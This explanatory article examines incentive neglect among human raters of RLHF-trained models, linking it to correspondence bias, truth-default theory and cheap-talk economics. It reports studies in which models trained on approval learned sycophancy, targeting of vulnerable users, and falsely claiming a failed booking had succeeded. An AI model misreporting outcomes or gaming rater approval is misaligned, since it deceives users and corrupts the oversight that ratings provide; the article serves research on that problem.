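# Incentive neglect among human raters of AI models trained on their approval

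## What is incentive neglect, and why does it matter for people who rate AI outputs?

Incentive neglect is the tendency to adjust a judgement too little for what the sender of a message stood to gain from it. For example, a saver hears a broker praise a fund, learns that the broker earns a commission on it, and ends up almost as keen on the fund as if a disinterested friend had praised it. Psychologists and economists have studied this for decades, mostly in cases where both the sender and the judge are people. The question now also arises for people who rate AI models' answers, because their ratings train the models. This gives a model something to gain from a good rating, even if it has no wishes of its own.

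Incentive neglect requires three conditions. The receiver, meaning whoever judges or acts on the message, knows the sender's incentive or could find it out. The incentive changes what the sender says. The receiver then adjusts their judgement too little to account for it. A saver who has no way to learn about a broker's commission is uninformed, so the first condition fails. If the broker would have recommended the same fund without a commission, the saver makes no mistake by ignoring it. A receiver who discounts a message, giving it less weight because of the sender's incentive, still shows some neglect if the discount is too small.

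### How a rater's approval becomes the model's incentive

A large language model first learns to predict text from a huge amount of writing. Developers then shape its behaviour in several further stages, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and optimising the language model to score well on that reward model.

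Raters usually give feedback by comparing two answers the model produced to the same prompt and marking which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook revised in November 2026, describes scales that run from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, though developers commonly reduce these marks to a win or loss.

People are too slow and expensive to score every answer that training produces, so developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict raters' choices. It gives each answer a score r. Under the usual formula, called Bradley–Terry, the chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and if A leads by one point, raters prefer it about 73% of the time. Developers fit the reward model by finding the scores that best reproduce the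 choices raters made.

Optimisation then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse the ideal solution, which practical algorithms approximate. In that solution, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how strongly training favours high scores. When β is 1 and one answer scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 2.7.

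This procedure rewards truth only when a rater can recognise it. The reward model learns from approval, so a language model can exploit what Casper and colleagues call "the difference between what is good and what is evaluated positively". Phrasing that makes a wrong answer look right earns a higher score, so training makes such phrasing more common.

A model can have an incentive without wanting anything. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) says that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour raises the reward it receives in training. The paper reserves the word "intent" for a system that reasons or plans about how its behaviour serves an objective, and notes that a system may never act on an incentive it has. Irving and Askell (2019) write in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that a system trained on human judgements might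 have no notion of truth apart from the answers people call best. A broker who slants the facts usually knows it, whereas a model may have no separate notion of the truth to depart from. The rater is still in much the same position as someone dealing with the broker, because both receive messages shaped by a process that favours whatever wins approval.

RLHF is now only part of this later training. For mathematics and code, developers increasingly base rewards on whether a program finds the answer correct. AI models also supply some of the comparisons that people once made. But according to Lambert, the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Human approval matters most for tasks that a program can't grade, such as advice, explanation and open-ended argument.

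### A worked example

Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly, and a rater who cannot check the facts judges only whether each answer looks convincing. Before training on ratings, 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones look convincing. After training, the figures are 90% and 70%, although the model has learned no new facts.

| Out of 100 answers | Before training | After training |
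|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | 40 | 45 |
| Wrong and convincing | 20 | 35 |
| Correct and unconvincing | 10 | 5 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | 30 | 15 |
| Probability that a convincing answer is correct | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Before training, 40 of the 60 convincing answers are correct, so a convincing answer is correct with probability 0.67. After training, 45 of 80 are correct, and the probability falls to 0.56. A rater who knows about the training and still reports 0.67 neglects the incentive completely. A rater who reports 0.62 has made a little under half of the adjustment. Reporting 0.50 overcorrects, because a convincing answer is still somewhat more likely to be right than wrong. If the rater accepts every convincing answer, approvals rise from 60 to 80 in every hundred while the model's accuracy stays at 50%. The false positive rate (the share of wrong answers the rater accepts)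 rises from 40% to 70%.

The numbers are invented, but there is reason to expect the pattern, because a reward for looking convincing is the same for right and wrong answers. Under the formula above, a bonus large enough to lift wrong answers from 40% convincing to 70% would lift correct ones only from 80% to about 93%, since they had less room to improve. Raters who had another way to tell right answers from wrong ones would weaken this effect, because their ratings would also reward accuracy.

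A rater can easily learn that a model has trained on ratings, but the 70% figure is harder to learn, and the rater may not even know which version of the model wrote a given answer. If half of the answers come from the untrained version and half from the trained one, 85 of every 140 convincing answers are correct, so a rater who cannot tell the versions apart should report 0.61. That is still below 0.67, but the required adjustment has roughly halved. An experiment in which raters accept more wrong answers after training therefore does not by itself establish neglect, which also depends on what the raters knew about the model and what they could have worked out from that. Economists' formal models of biased senders extend the same reasoning to senders who choose their words with the listener's reaction in mind.

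### Persuasion as a by-product and persuasion on instruction

Some models learn to persuade because their training rewards approval, even though nobody asked them to. A persuasion-optimized model is any model whose training rewards the approval or agreement of judges, whether or not anyone meant it to persuade. The term excludes models that are only prompted to be persuasive. Experiments on AI persuasion use both kinds, and results from one do not always apply to the other.

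Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced the by-product kind in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals from simulated users. In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed out of the user's sight, and users tended to mark the chatbot down when it admitted the error. Over repeated rounds of training, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to raise doubts about whether the trip was a good idea. In a therapy-like setting, the model learned to single out vulnerable users, even when they made up only 2% of the population, while behaving properly with the rest. Because other language models played the users, the study is good evidence of how optimisation exploits approval that can be gamed, but weak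 evidence of how readily human raters would give such approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), whose tests with human evaluators are discussed later, calls this kind of result unintended sophistry.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the instructed kind, in which models are deliberately optimized to persuade. In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, the researchers told 19 models to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Simply telling the models to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.34 percentage points relative to a control group, and telling them to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.60. The team also trained a reward model to predict changes in belief and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate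 replies at each turn, which added 2.32 points for the open-source models. Where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate.

People who want to discount a model's persuasiveness need a different correction depending on whether the model was instructed to persuade or trained on approval. Once people learn that a chatbot is arguing for a policy, they know which position to be more skeptical of. A model trained on approval tends to make whatever answer it gives look good, so raters have to give less weight to how convincing any answer looks, and favoring the opposite answer wouldn't help. People may well manage the first correction better, since they are used to declared advocates. The tasks also differ, because Hackenburg's participants reported their own political opinions, while raters mark answers for quality or correctness.

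### Other reasons for approving a wrong answer

Raters can miss an error without neglecting the incentive. Casper and colleagues cite a study by Saunders and colleagues in which evaluators with no time limit overlooked more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. In the worked example, a rater who finds no fault in a wrong answer and gives it a 0.56 chance of being correct has missed the error but fully allowed for the incentive. More time and better tools help raters find errors, whereas incentive neglect concerns what they conclude after looking and finding none.

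Automation bias is closer to incentive neglect and easier to confuse with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as relying too heavily on automated outputs while setting aside information that contradicts them. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, reproduces Mosier and colleagues' formal definition, which covers both overlooking a problem because the system failed to flag it and following the system when its advice is wrong. Much of the early evidence comes from aviation and monitoring tasks, where the system gains nothing from the operator's trust. Automation bias concerns how much people trust a machine in general, while incentive neglect concerns how little that trust responds to the machine's incentives. For example, a rater might report a probability of 0.80 before training and 0.72 after it. Both figures are too high, which looks like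 automation bias, but the odds have fallen by exactly the proportion that the change in training calls for, so the rater shows no incentive neglect. A study can separate the two by holding the machine constant and varying either its incentive or what raters know about that incentive.

Some raters also like agreement for its own sake. This can lead to sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may favour a reply because it feels supportive, or because the rater shares the user's misconception. In the first case, the rater may know that the reply is wrong, and discounting the sender's claims would not change the rating. To see how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user voiced a false belief or challenged the model's answer, generated 64 agreeing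 and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. Because the reward models were fitted to people's choices, the scores don't show whether people liked agreement or mistakenly believed the agreeing answer was true.

### How rating differs from taking advice

Most research on incentive neglect concerns people who take advice, such as clients, patients and buyers. They usually make one decision at a time and live with the result. Raters judge many outputs in a row, often for a fee per item. Casper and colleagues note that being paid this way gives raters a reason to cut corners. Lambert says a typical data contract runs for about six weeks, with a new batch of ratings each week.

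A rater who sees hundreds of answers from one model could learn its habits, but learning which habits go with wrong answers requires sometimes finding out which answers were wrong, and raters seldom do. The saver, by contrast, eventually sees what the fund returned. The standard case in *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, is a model with more expertise than its raters, who may not immediately be able to tell how good its outputs are.

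When a rater compares two answers, both usually come from the same model or closely related ones, with the same incentive behind them. A rater who trusts both less by the same amount still prefers the same one. The preference can change only if the rater discounts one answer more than the other, for instance by giving less credit to one answer's confident tone and more to a checkable calculation in the other. Lambert points out that the preferred answer only has to be better than the other, and both may be wrong. Findings about how much people lower their overall trust in an adviser therefore apply more directly to raters who mark single answers as correct or incorrect than to those who choose between two.

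The largest difference is that a rater's misplaced trust changes the model, whereas a saver's misplaced trust costs the saver money and leaves the broker much as before. If raters prefer answers with some misleading habit in 62% of comparisons, the reward model will score that habit about half a point higher. With β at 1, one round of training then takes the habit from 40% of answers to about 52%, and a second round with the same rater preference, starting from the new model, takes it to about 64%. Developers do train in rounds like these, because ratings are most useful when they concern the current model's own answers, so raters keep judging a model that earlier ratings have shaped. The same mechanism can also make a misleading habit rarer. When Shapira and colleagues picked the highest-scoring reply from ever larger samples, agreement with the user's mistake rose on prompts where the reward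 model scored agreement higher and fell on prompts where it scored correction higher.

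## Why do people take statements at face value when they know what prompted them?

Social psychologists first encountered incentive neglect when studying how people judge sincerity. When a coach orders a debater to argue one side, the speech should reveal little about what the debater believes, yet audiences tend to infer that the debater agrees with it. This is called correspondence bias, the tendency to infer that behaviour reflects a person's real attitude or character when the situation explains it. As with the saver and the broker, the receiver knows about a pressure on the sender but allows too little for it. However, the audience is judging whether the debater is sincere, whereas a rater has to decide whether an answer is good. Someone can decide that a debater sincerely admires Fidel Castro without thinking any better of Castro.

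### The Castro essays

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 Duke University students a 200-word essay on Castro's Cuba that either defended or criticised Castro. They told the students it was another student's exam answer. The exam question above the essay either told the writer which side to take or left the choice open. The students then filled in a ten-item attitude questionnaire as they thought the writer would, for a total score from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for). A second experiment presented the essay as a draft speech for a college debate, in which either the debater or the team's adviser had picked the side.

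| Average attitude that readers attributed to the writer | Pro-Castro essay | Anti-Castro essay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| First experiment, side assigned | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |
| Second experiment, writer chose the side | 57.7 | 22.9 | 34.8 |
| Second experiment, side assigned | 41.3 | 23.7 | 17.6 |

In both experiments, knowing about the assignment cut the gap between readers' judgments of the two writers roughly in half. If readers had thought the assignment fully explained the essays, they would have judged the two writers about the same.

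In their second experiment, Jones and Harris checked whether some readers had missed the instructions. Readers of the assigned pro-Castro essay rated the writer's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Some students in that experiment had first written an assigned speech themselves, but this made no systematic difference to how they judged someone else in the same position. In a third experiment, 121 listeners heard tape-recorded speeches on racial segregation. Jones and Harris made clear that the speaker had a list of ready-made arguments, so a fluent speech need not reflect long-held conviction, but the listeners still inferred views that matched the speech.

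Readers were more divided than the averages suggest. In the first experiment, judgements of the assigned pro-Castro essay varied more than eight times as much as judgements in any other group. Some readers seem to have disregarded the essay almost entirely, while others took it nearly at face value. A similar split among raters would still affect training, because a reward model learns from all their ratings together. If a quarter of raters always prefer answers with some misleading habit and the rest have no preference, answers with the habit still win 62.5% of comparisons.

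The basic result has held up well. Edward Jones called it "a candidate for the most robust and repeatable finding in social psychology". Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) quote him but doubt the usual interpretation of the result. The Many Labs 2 project repeated 28 psychology experiments across dozens of countries. In its assigned-essay task on the death penalty, more than 7,000 participants also attributed very different attitudes to writers who had been instructed to argue opposite sides.

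### How much of the gap is a mistake?

An assigned pro-Castro essay is still weak evidence that its writer supports Castro, because some opponents would refuse the assignment or write something half-hearted. Suppose 20 out of 100 students support Castro, and all of them would write the assigned defence, as would 64 of the 80 opponents. The chance that a given writer is a supporter then rises from 20% to about 24%. If only half of the opponents would comply, it rises to 33%. Walker and colleagues ask in *Reconsidering the 'bias' in 'the correspondence bias'* whether the effect is a bias at all. In earlier work, they objected that psychologists had measured readers against a benchmark that assumes situations fully determine what people do. The objection is sound, so the gap can't all count as error. But it would justify a large gap only if readers thought that many opponents would have refused,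 which is hard to reconcile with how little freedom they believed the writer had.

The method may also push people into using the essay. In *The Perceived Value of Constrained Behavior*, most readers said that an assigned essay was not useful for judging its writer, but their judgements still leaned clearly towards the essay's view. In a second experiment, people thought better of a judge who had drawn a fairly extreme conclusion about the writer than of one who had discounted the essay. Korean researchers later let readers answer that no accurate judgement was possible. More readers said so when the writer had no choice, and those readers did not attribute the essay's view to the writer. But more than half of those who read assigned essays thought they could judge accurately, and they showed the usual bias. Some of the measured effect thus comes from requiring a judgement when people would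 rather give none, and rating tasks often require one too.

### Four places to go wrong

Gilbert and Malone (1995), in *The Correspondence Bias*, argue that the search for a single cause of the bias failed because several different errors produce it. To judge a speaker fairly, an observer has to notice the situation, know how people usually behave in it, perceive accurately what the speaker did, and then adjust the conclusion for the situation.

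Observers often cannot see the situation that shaped what someone said or did. In a mock quiz show that Gilbert and Malone describe, experimenters randomly assigned some people to write questions from their own obscure knowledge and others to answer them. Observers concluded that the questioners were brighter, although anyone would look clever when choosing the questions. This cause falls partly outside incentive neglect, because some observers, such as a rater who has never heard of RLHF, may not know about the incentive.

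Observers may recognize the pressure on a person but underestimate its strength. When a psychologist asked students whether they would agree to write an essay against their own views, nearly three quarters predicted that they would refuse. In experiments, almost everyone complies. People who think they would have resisted will infer too much about someone else's views from that person's compliance. Similarly, a rater may know that a model was trained on approval but suppose that the training changed its answers only slightly.

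The third error comes from knowing about the situation. In an experiment by Snyder and Frankel, people watched a silent film of a woman being interviewed. Some learned beforehand that the topic was sex, and they saw so much anxiety in her behaviour that they judged her an anxious person even after allowing for the topic. Others learned the topic only after watching and made the proper allowance. Gilbert and Malone add that expectations can have the opposite effect or none, depending on how ambiguous the behaviour is.

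The fourth error, and the purest case of incentive neglect, is to draw a conclusion about the person first and then adjust it too little for what prompted the statement.

Gilbert and Malone point out that social psychologists pick situations whose power people will underestimate, because those make interesting experiments. The laboratory results therefore show that people can make the error, but not how often they make it in ordinary life.

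### Judging while busy

According to the two-step account, people correct too little for a speaker's situation because correcting takes attention. They first characterise the speaker from what they see, quickly and with little effort, and then correct for the situation. A distraction should therefore weaken the correction but leave the first impression intact. Gilbert, Pelham and Krull (1988) tested this prediction in two experiments in *On Cognitive Busyness*.

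In the first experiment, 47 women watched seven silent clips of a woman talking to a stranger. She looked anxious in five of them. Subtitles gave the topic of each conversation. Half of the viewers saw embarrassing topics in the anxious clips (sexual fantasies, public humiliation), while the rest saw only harmless ones (world travel, great books). Viewers with no other task rated her as a less anxious person when the topics were embarrassing, by 2.5 points on a 13-point scale. Other viewers had to memorise the topics as they watched. They recalled the topics better than those without this task but barely used them to explain her nervousness, and the difference in their ratings shrank to 0.4 points.

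The second experiment came closer to the Castro essays. Listeners heard a student read a speech for or against legal abortion, knowing that the experimenter had assigned the side at random. On a 13-point scale of support for legal abortion, listeners with no further task rated the student who argued for it 3.3 points higher than the student who argued against it. Among listeners who expected to write and give their own speech later, the gap was 6.4 points. These busier listeners remembered the assigned side just as well and were equally sure of their judgements. The results are hard to reconcile with the view that people are simply making a sensible inference, because both groups had the same information and at most one gap can be the right response to it.

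The statistical evidence is modest, since each analysis covered 47 people in four groups and the crucial interactions only just passed the usual threshold, at p = .05 and p < .03. The second analysis excluded 16 students who had seen through the deception. Gilbert and colleagues describe the bias in undistracted people as reliable but "very small", which seems inconsistent with a Castro effect half as large for assigned essays as for freely chosen ones. In follow-up work, Gilbert and Osborne tested whether people could correct these judgements once the distraction had ended. Sometimes they could, but conclusions they had already drawn from the first impression tended to persist.

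Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone applied the two steps to judging whether statements are true, which is closer to what raters do than judging the speaker. Their participants read crime reports in which false sentences were printed in red, then recommended a prison term. Distracted readers recommended terms nearly twice as long when the false details made the crime look worse as when they made it look milder. Undistracted readers showed only a small difference. Later experiments by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov limited the finding by showing that distraction did little harm when learning that a statement was false told people something useful. Learning that an answer is wrong is useful to a rater in this sense, so the danger is probably smaller than the crime-report experiment suggests.

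### Presuming honesty

The two-step account assumes that the receiver notices the pressure on the speaker. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, places the failure earlier. According to his truth-default theory, people passively presume that others are honest and usually don't consider deception unless something prompts them to, such as an apparent motive to deceive, a shifty manner, a story that contradicts itself or the known facts, or a warning from someone else. If the trigger is strong enough, the receiver becomes suspicious, looks for evidence, and then either concludes that the speaker is lying or goes back to believing them.

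Levine considers the default sensible, since most messages are honest and a few prolific liars tell a large share of the lies. Bond and DePaulo's 2006 meta-analysis of lie-detection experiments found that people correctly classified 61% of truths and 47% of lies, or 54% overall when the two are equally common. With nine truths for every lie, the same judges would be right about 60% of the time. Participants in these experiments know they are looking for lies, so the figures probably understate how trusting people usually are.

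Truth-default theory and the two-step account can both be right about different stages of judgement, but they suggest different remedies. If people notice the incentive but correct too little for it, more time and fewer distractions should help even without a warning. If the incentive never comes to mind, extra time may change little, but a reminder could change a lot. Warnings about a chatbot's aims try to provide that reminder. Levine's theory is about lies, but people presume they are being told the truth in the same way when a model has no intent to deceive.

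### When people do suspect a motive

Levine's list of triggers includes an apparent motive, and Fein, Hilton and Miller had already shown its effect in 1990. In their first experiment, readers who learned that a writer had followed instructions showed the usual correspondence bias, while those who received hints that the writer was trying to ingratiate himself resisted it. A second experiment had the same outcome when the suspected motive was a wish to get out of an unwanted job. The third ruled out the possibility that suspicious people simply refuse to draw any conclusions about character.

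An instruction and an ulterior motive can explain the same behaviour equally well, but surprisingly, only the motive kept readers from taking statements at face value. Fein and colleagues suggest that suspicion makes people think harder because they have rival explanations to weigh, whereas an instruction gives them a single explanation, which they accept without working out what it implies. This result counts somewhat against the expectation that declared advocates are the easiest speakers to discount, although the readers were judging sincerity rather than truth. The Castro experiments also can't represent every case of incentive neglect, because a commission is the kind of motive that ought to make a saver suspicious, provided the saver thinks of it while the broker is talking.

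In later experiments, Fein and Hilton found that suspicion could make people see someone in a worse light even when they weren't convinced that the suspected motive had influenced the behaviour, particularly if that person's actions might affect them. A suspicious rater might mark down sound answers along with unsound ones, which would reduce the false positive rate without improving the ratings.

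People can overestimate incentives, too. Miller and Ratner (1998) asked students how many of their peers would agree to give blood, with and without a payment of $15. The students expected the payment to nearly double the number of volunteers, but it raised agreement by only about ten percentage points among those actually asked. Kruger and Gilovich (1999) found a related pattern, which they called naive cynicism. They asked married couples to divide responsibility for good and bad events in the household, and to predict how their spouses would do so. Husbands and wives expected each other to claim the credit and avoid the blame, but people tended to claim extra responsibility for both. Gilbert and Malone cite an older example, in which supervisors who had watched a worker closely attributed the worker's honesty to being watched.

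These findings can be reconciled with incentive neglect because the tasks differ. Miller and Ratner's students were predicting what other people would do, and the question stated the payment. A saver listening to a broker is attending to a persuasive message, with the commission in the background. The saver could be cynical about brokers in general and still fail to apply that cynicism to the fund being recommended. The cynicism studies do rule out the idea that people lack the concept of a biased sender or think incentives are weak.

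Being evaluated can also make people suspicious. Kramer (1994), in *The Sinister Attribution Error*, draws on research in which people who felt evaluated overestimated how much attention they were getting and came to distrust others' intentions. Raters' employers check the quality of their ratings, but the distrust Kramer describes would fall on the employer or the checkers. It might make raters more anxious to give the expected answer without making them doubt the model more.

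### Are people gullible at all?

In a 2010 paper, Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues raised a more general objection to the idea that receivers are trusting. They argued that communication lasts only if it benefits both sides, since receivers would do better to stop listening if senders could regularly mislead them for their own gain. People must therefore have ways of filtering what they hear, which the paper calls epistemic vigilance. Vigilance towards the source means judging whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, and vigilance towards the content means checking whether a claim fits with what the listener already believes. In his later book *Not Born Yesterday*, Mercier applies the argument to propaganda and advertising, and contends that most attempts at mass persuasion fail because people reject claims that seem implausible or come from sources they have no reason to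 trust.

Levine would accept much of Sperber and colleagues' account, since his triggers look similar to the cues they describe. But he thinks people believe by default when no cue is present, whereas Sperber and colleagues think some monitoring continues in the background, as a pedestrian in a crowd watches for collisions without thinking about it. On either view, people will mostly believe a message that gives them no grounds for doubt.

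The evolutionary argument explains why people should have defences against other people, who can lose a reputation or a friendship by lying, but it doesn't guarantee that raters have defences against a new kind of sender, such as an AI model. Checking a message's content also depends on what the receiver knows, so it protects raters least when the model knows more than they do.

### What rating work has in common with these experiments

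None of the experiments above used paid raters, so their relevance to rating depends on how similar the conditions are. One shared condition is time pressure, since raters paid by the item have a reason to hurry. Many also have to keep guidelines in mind while they read, much as Gilbert's viewers had to memorise topics. On the two-step account, raters under these demands would still form a first impression of an answer but would adjust it less for the model's training. More reminders about the training might not help an overloaded rater, because Gilbert's distracted viewers remembered the relevant facts well. Making information about a situation easier to process has reduced correspondence bias among the people most prone to it, which suggests putting the reminder on the rating screen instead of adding a page to the guidelines.

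Rating many answers could make raters more or less likely to correct their first impressions. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that people may learn to correct automatically in familiar settings, so a rater on a six-week contract might come to distrust a certain kind of fluent answer without effort. But raters seldom find out which answers were wrong, so practice may mostly help them form first impressions faster.

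The absence of a visible motive is probably the closest match to the raters' situation, and the most worrying. An answer on a rating screen has no commission attached and doesn't come from anyone obviously trying to please, although studies of flattery suggest that people can miss even a fairly plain motive when the praise is for them. Raters also see few of the other triggers for suspicion on Levine's list. A confused manner, an internal contradiction or a clash with something the rater knows would all tend to lower the rating, so training tends to remove them. The remaining triggers would be a warning from a third party and the rater's own general knowledge of how such models are made.

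Raters usually have to give a verdict, too, like the readers who said an essay was useless but still relied on it. Going by the Korean results, a "cannot tell" option might remove some of the error, but only among raters who recognise that they can't tell. Holding raters to account for their verdicts is a limited remedy. In Belgian experiments with the essay task, expecting to answer for a judgement did not by itself remove the bias once readers had the essay in front of them.

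People's purpose in making a judgement may matter more. Gilbert and Malone describe experiments by Krull in which observers tried to understand a situation instead of the person in it. They drew conclusions about the situation first, and when distracted they made too little allowance for the person's character. Raters normally start from the answer because their task is to judge its quality. Someone trying to work out what the training had rewarded would start from the incentive, and Krull's results suggest they would be more likely to err by attributing too much of the answer to the training.

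## How much should a listener discount a biased speaker, and how much do listeners discount?

The assigned-essay experiments suggest that readers correct too little for a writer's situation, but they can't show by how much, because nobody knows exactly how large the correction should be. Economists study simpler messages, often a single number, so they can calculate the right correction and compare it with the one listeners make.

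Suppose a broker knows that a fund will return 4% next year but always adds 3 percentage points to the forecast because of a commission. The broker forecasts 7%, and a saver who knows about the habit should subtract 3 points. In general, when a speaker reports the truth plus a bias b, the listener should subtract b. A listener who subtracts only a share s of the bias is wrong by (1 − s)b. For example, a saver who subtracts only 1 point expects 6%, which is 2 points too high.

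A constant, known bias destroys no information, because savers can subtract it from each forecast to get the true return. Savers who don't know the size of the bias do worse. If half of all brokers add nothing and half add 6 points, subtracting 3 is right on average but off by 3 points every time. The uncertainty makes the savers' estimates less accurate, but it doesn't justify a smaller average discount. Raters who don't know how much training changed a model's answers are in a similar position.

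The subtraction rule also assumes that the broker doesn't react. Once savers start subtracting 3 points, the broker can forecast 10% to make them expect 7%, and savers who anticipate this will subtract more.

### Why biased speakers become vague

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a biased speaker who can say anything without penalty and a listener who can't check what the speaker says. They looked for equilibria, in which neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone.

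In the standard example, the truth x is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The listener picks an action y and wants it to equal x. The speaker knows x and wants y to equal x + b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between y and its own ideal, and both sides know b. Exact reports can't last, because the speaker would add b if the listener believed them and 2b if the listener subtracted b.

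Rough reports can be stable. Suppose the speaker says only "low" when x is below some cut-off c and "high" when it is above. The listener responds with the middle of the reported range, which is c/2 for "low" and (1 + c)/2 for "high". A speaker who sees a value at the cut-off must be indifferent between the two words, so the response the speaker prefers, c + b, must be halfway between the listener's two responses. This gives c + b = (1 + 2c)/4, or c = 1/2 − 2b.

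With a bias of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3, and the listener chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A speaker who sees 0.25 would like the listener to choose 0.35, but the messages are too vague to allow a small exaggeration. Saying "high" would lead to a choice 0.3 above what the speaker wants, while "low" leads to one 0.2 below it, so the speaker truthfully says "low".

As the bias grows, the cut-off falls, reaching zero when b is 0.25. At that bias or above, the speaker's words convey nothing, so the listener should ignore them and choose 0.5. Smaller biases allow finer distinctions. With a bias of 0.05, for example, the speaker can credibly distinguish three ranges, with boundaries at about 0.13 and 0.47. The lowest range is the narrowest because a speaker who wants the listener to choose a higher number is most believable when reporting a low one.

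The listener in this theory loses detail but is right on average. After hearing "high" from a speaker with a bias of 0.1, the listener chooses 0.65, which is the average true value when the speaker says "high". Incentive neglect therefore can't occur in this theory. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) points out that, if the theory held, stock analysts' bias would not deceive investors on average, and firms would want to remove the conflict of interest themselves because it only makes their advice less informative.

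### Reading silence as bad news

The theory changes when a speaker can withhold information but can't lie about it, as when a seller may publish a laboratory's test score or keep it private. A sceptical listener can then learn everything. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the study of such cases to papers that Grossman and Milgrom published in 1981.

Suppose products have test scores from 1 to 5, all equally common, and buyers pay according to the score they expect. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would expect a 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would earn more by publishing their scores. Silence would then mean a score between 1 and 3, with an average of 2, so sellers with a 3 would publish too. Silence would now mean a 1 or 2, so sellers with a 2 would also publish. Economists call this process unravelling, and it ends with buyers assuming that a silent seller has the lowest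 score.

Unravelling depends on buyers drawing the harsh conclusion at every step. When they don't, sellers with bad scores can hide among the better ones. Competition between informed senders, which Milgrom and Roberts analysed in 1986, can partly make up for buyers' lack of scepticism. Unravelling also depends on checkable evidence. A rater could treat a missing source as a bad sign if the model could have supplied a real one, but this reasoning fails if the rater gives invented sources equal credit.

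### Models of listeners who get it wrong

Kartik and colleagues add credulous listeners to Crawford and Sobel's theory. A speaker wants a crowd's average response to exceed the truth, x, by b. A share α of the crowd believes every report literally, while the rest work out the speaker's strategy. If the truth has no upper bound, the speaker reports x + b/α. The sophisticated listeners subtract b/α and recover the truth, and the credulous ones overestimate it by b/α.

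The broker whose fund will return 4% wants savers to expect 7% on average. If half of the savers are credulous, the broker forecasts 10%. The credulous half believe it, the others correctly expect 4%, and the average is 7%. If only a quarter are credulous, the broker forecasts 16%, and the average is again 7%. Having fewer credulous savers doesn't reduce the broker's influence on the average expectation, and the remaining credulous savers overestimate the return by more.

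A fixed amount of caution doesn't help either. If the credulous savers always took off 2 points, the broker would add 2 more. This result depends on credulous people believing any forecast, however high, and a real saver would presumably not believe a forecast of 60%. If the possible values have an upper limit, a speaker can fully reveal the truth only up to some threshold.

A second approach, which Crawford applied to deceptive messages in 2003, assumes that people reason only a limited number of steps. *Deceived while Rational* (Crawford, 2019) suggests that people who hear a message, even from an enemy, start with its literal meaning and only then consider the sender's incentives. This resembles the psychologists' two-step account. The simplest speaker tells the truth, and the simplest listener believes what the speaker says. A speaker one step ahead expects to be believed and adds b,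 and a listener one step ahead subtracts b. At the next step, speakers add 2b and listeners subtract 2b.

The table gives the saver's resulting error, in percentage points, when b is 3.

| Saver's discount | Broker adds 0 | Broker adds 3 | Broker adds 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +3 | +6 |
| 3 | −3 | 0 | +3 |
| 6 | −6 | −3 | 0 |

A saver who subtracts the textbook correction of 3 points ends up with an estimate 3 points too high if the broker expected the correction, and 3 points too low if the broker was honest. Knowing a speaker's incentive therefore isn't enough to determine the right discount, which also depends on how the speaker expects the listener to respond. The coin-jar experiment in the next section tests advisers who know that their listeners have learned of the conflict of interest.

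### Inferring too little

*Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) describes listeners who correctly predict how often speakers will take each action but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the speakers know. This mistake has little to do with believing speakers literally. The term "cursed" comes from the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction overpays after failing to consider why everyone else bid less.

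A number χ, between 0 and 1, measures the mistake. After a speaker acts, a cursed listener forms a weighted average of two beliefs, with weight 1 − χ on the correct conclusion and weight χ on the listener's prior belief. Eyster and Rabin illustrate this with a used car at a fixed price of $1,000. The car is equally likely to be worthless or to be worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. Only the owner of a worthless car would sell at that price, so a rational buyer refuses. A fully cursed buyer (χ = 1) infers nothing from the offer, values the car at $1,500 and buys it.

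The earlier example of a model that answers half of its questions correctly shows how incentive neglect differs from credulity. After the model is trained on approval, 45 of its 80 convincing answers and 5 of its 20 unconvincing ones are correct.

| Rater's estimate of the chance that an answer is correct | Convincing answer | Unconvincing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct inference | 0.56 | 0.25 |
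| Half cursed (χ = 0.5) | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Fully cursed (χ = 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ignores the effect of training | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Takes appearances literally | 1.00 | 0.00 |

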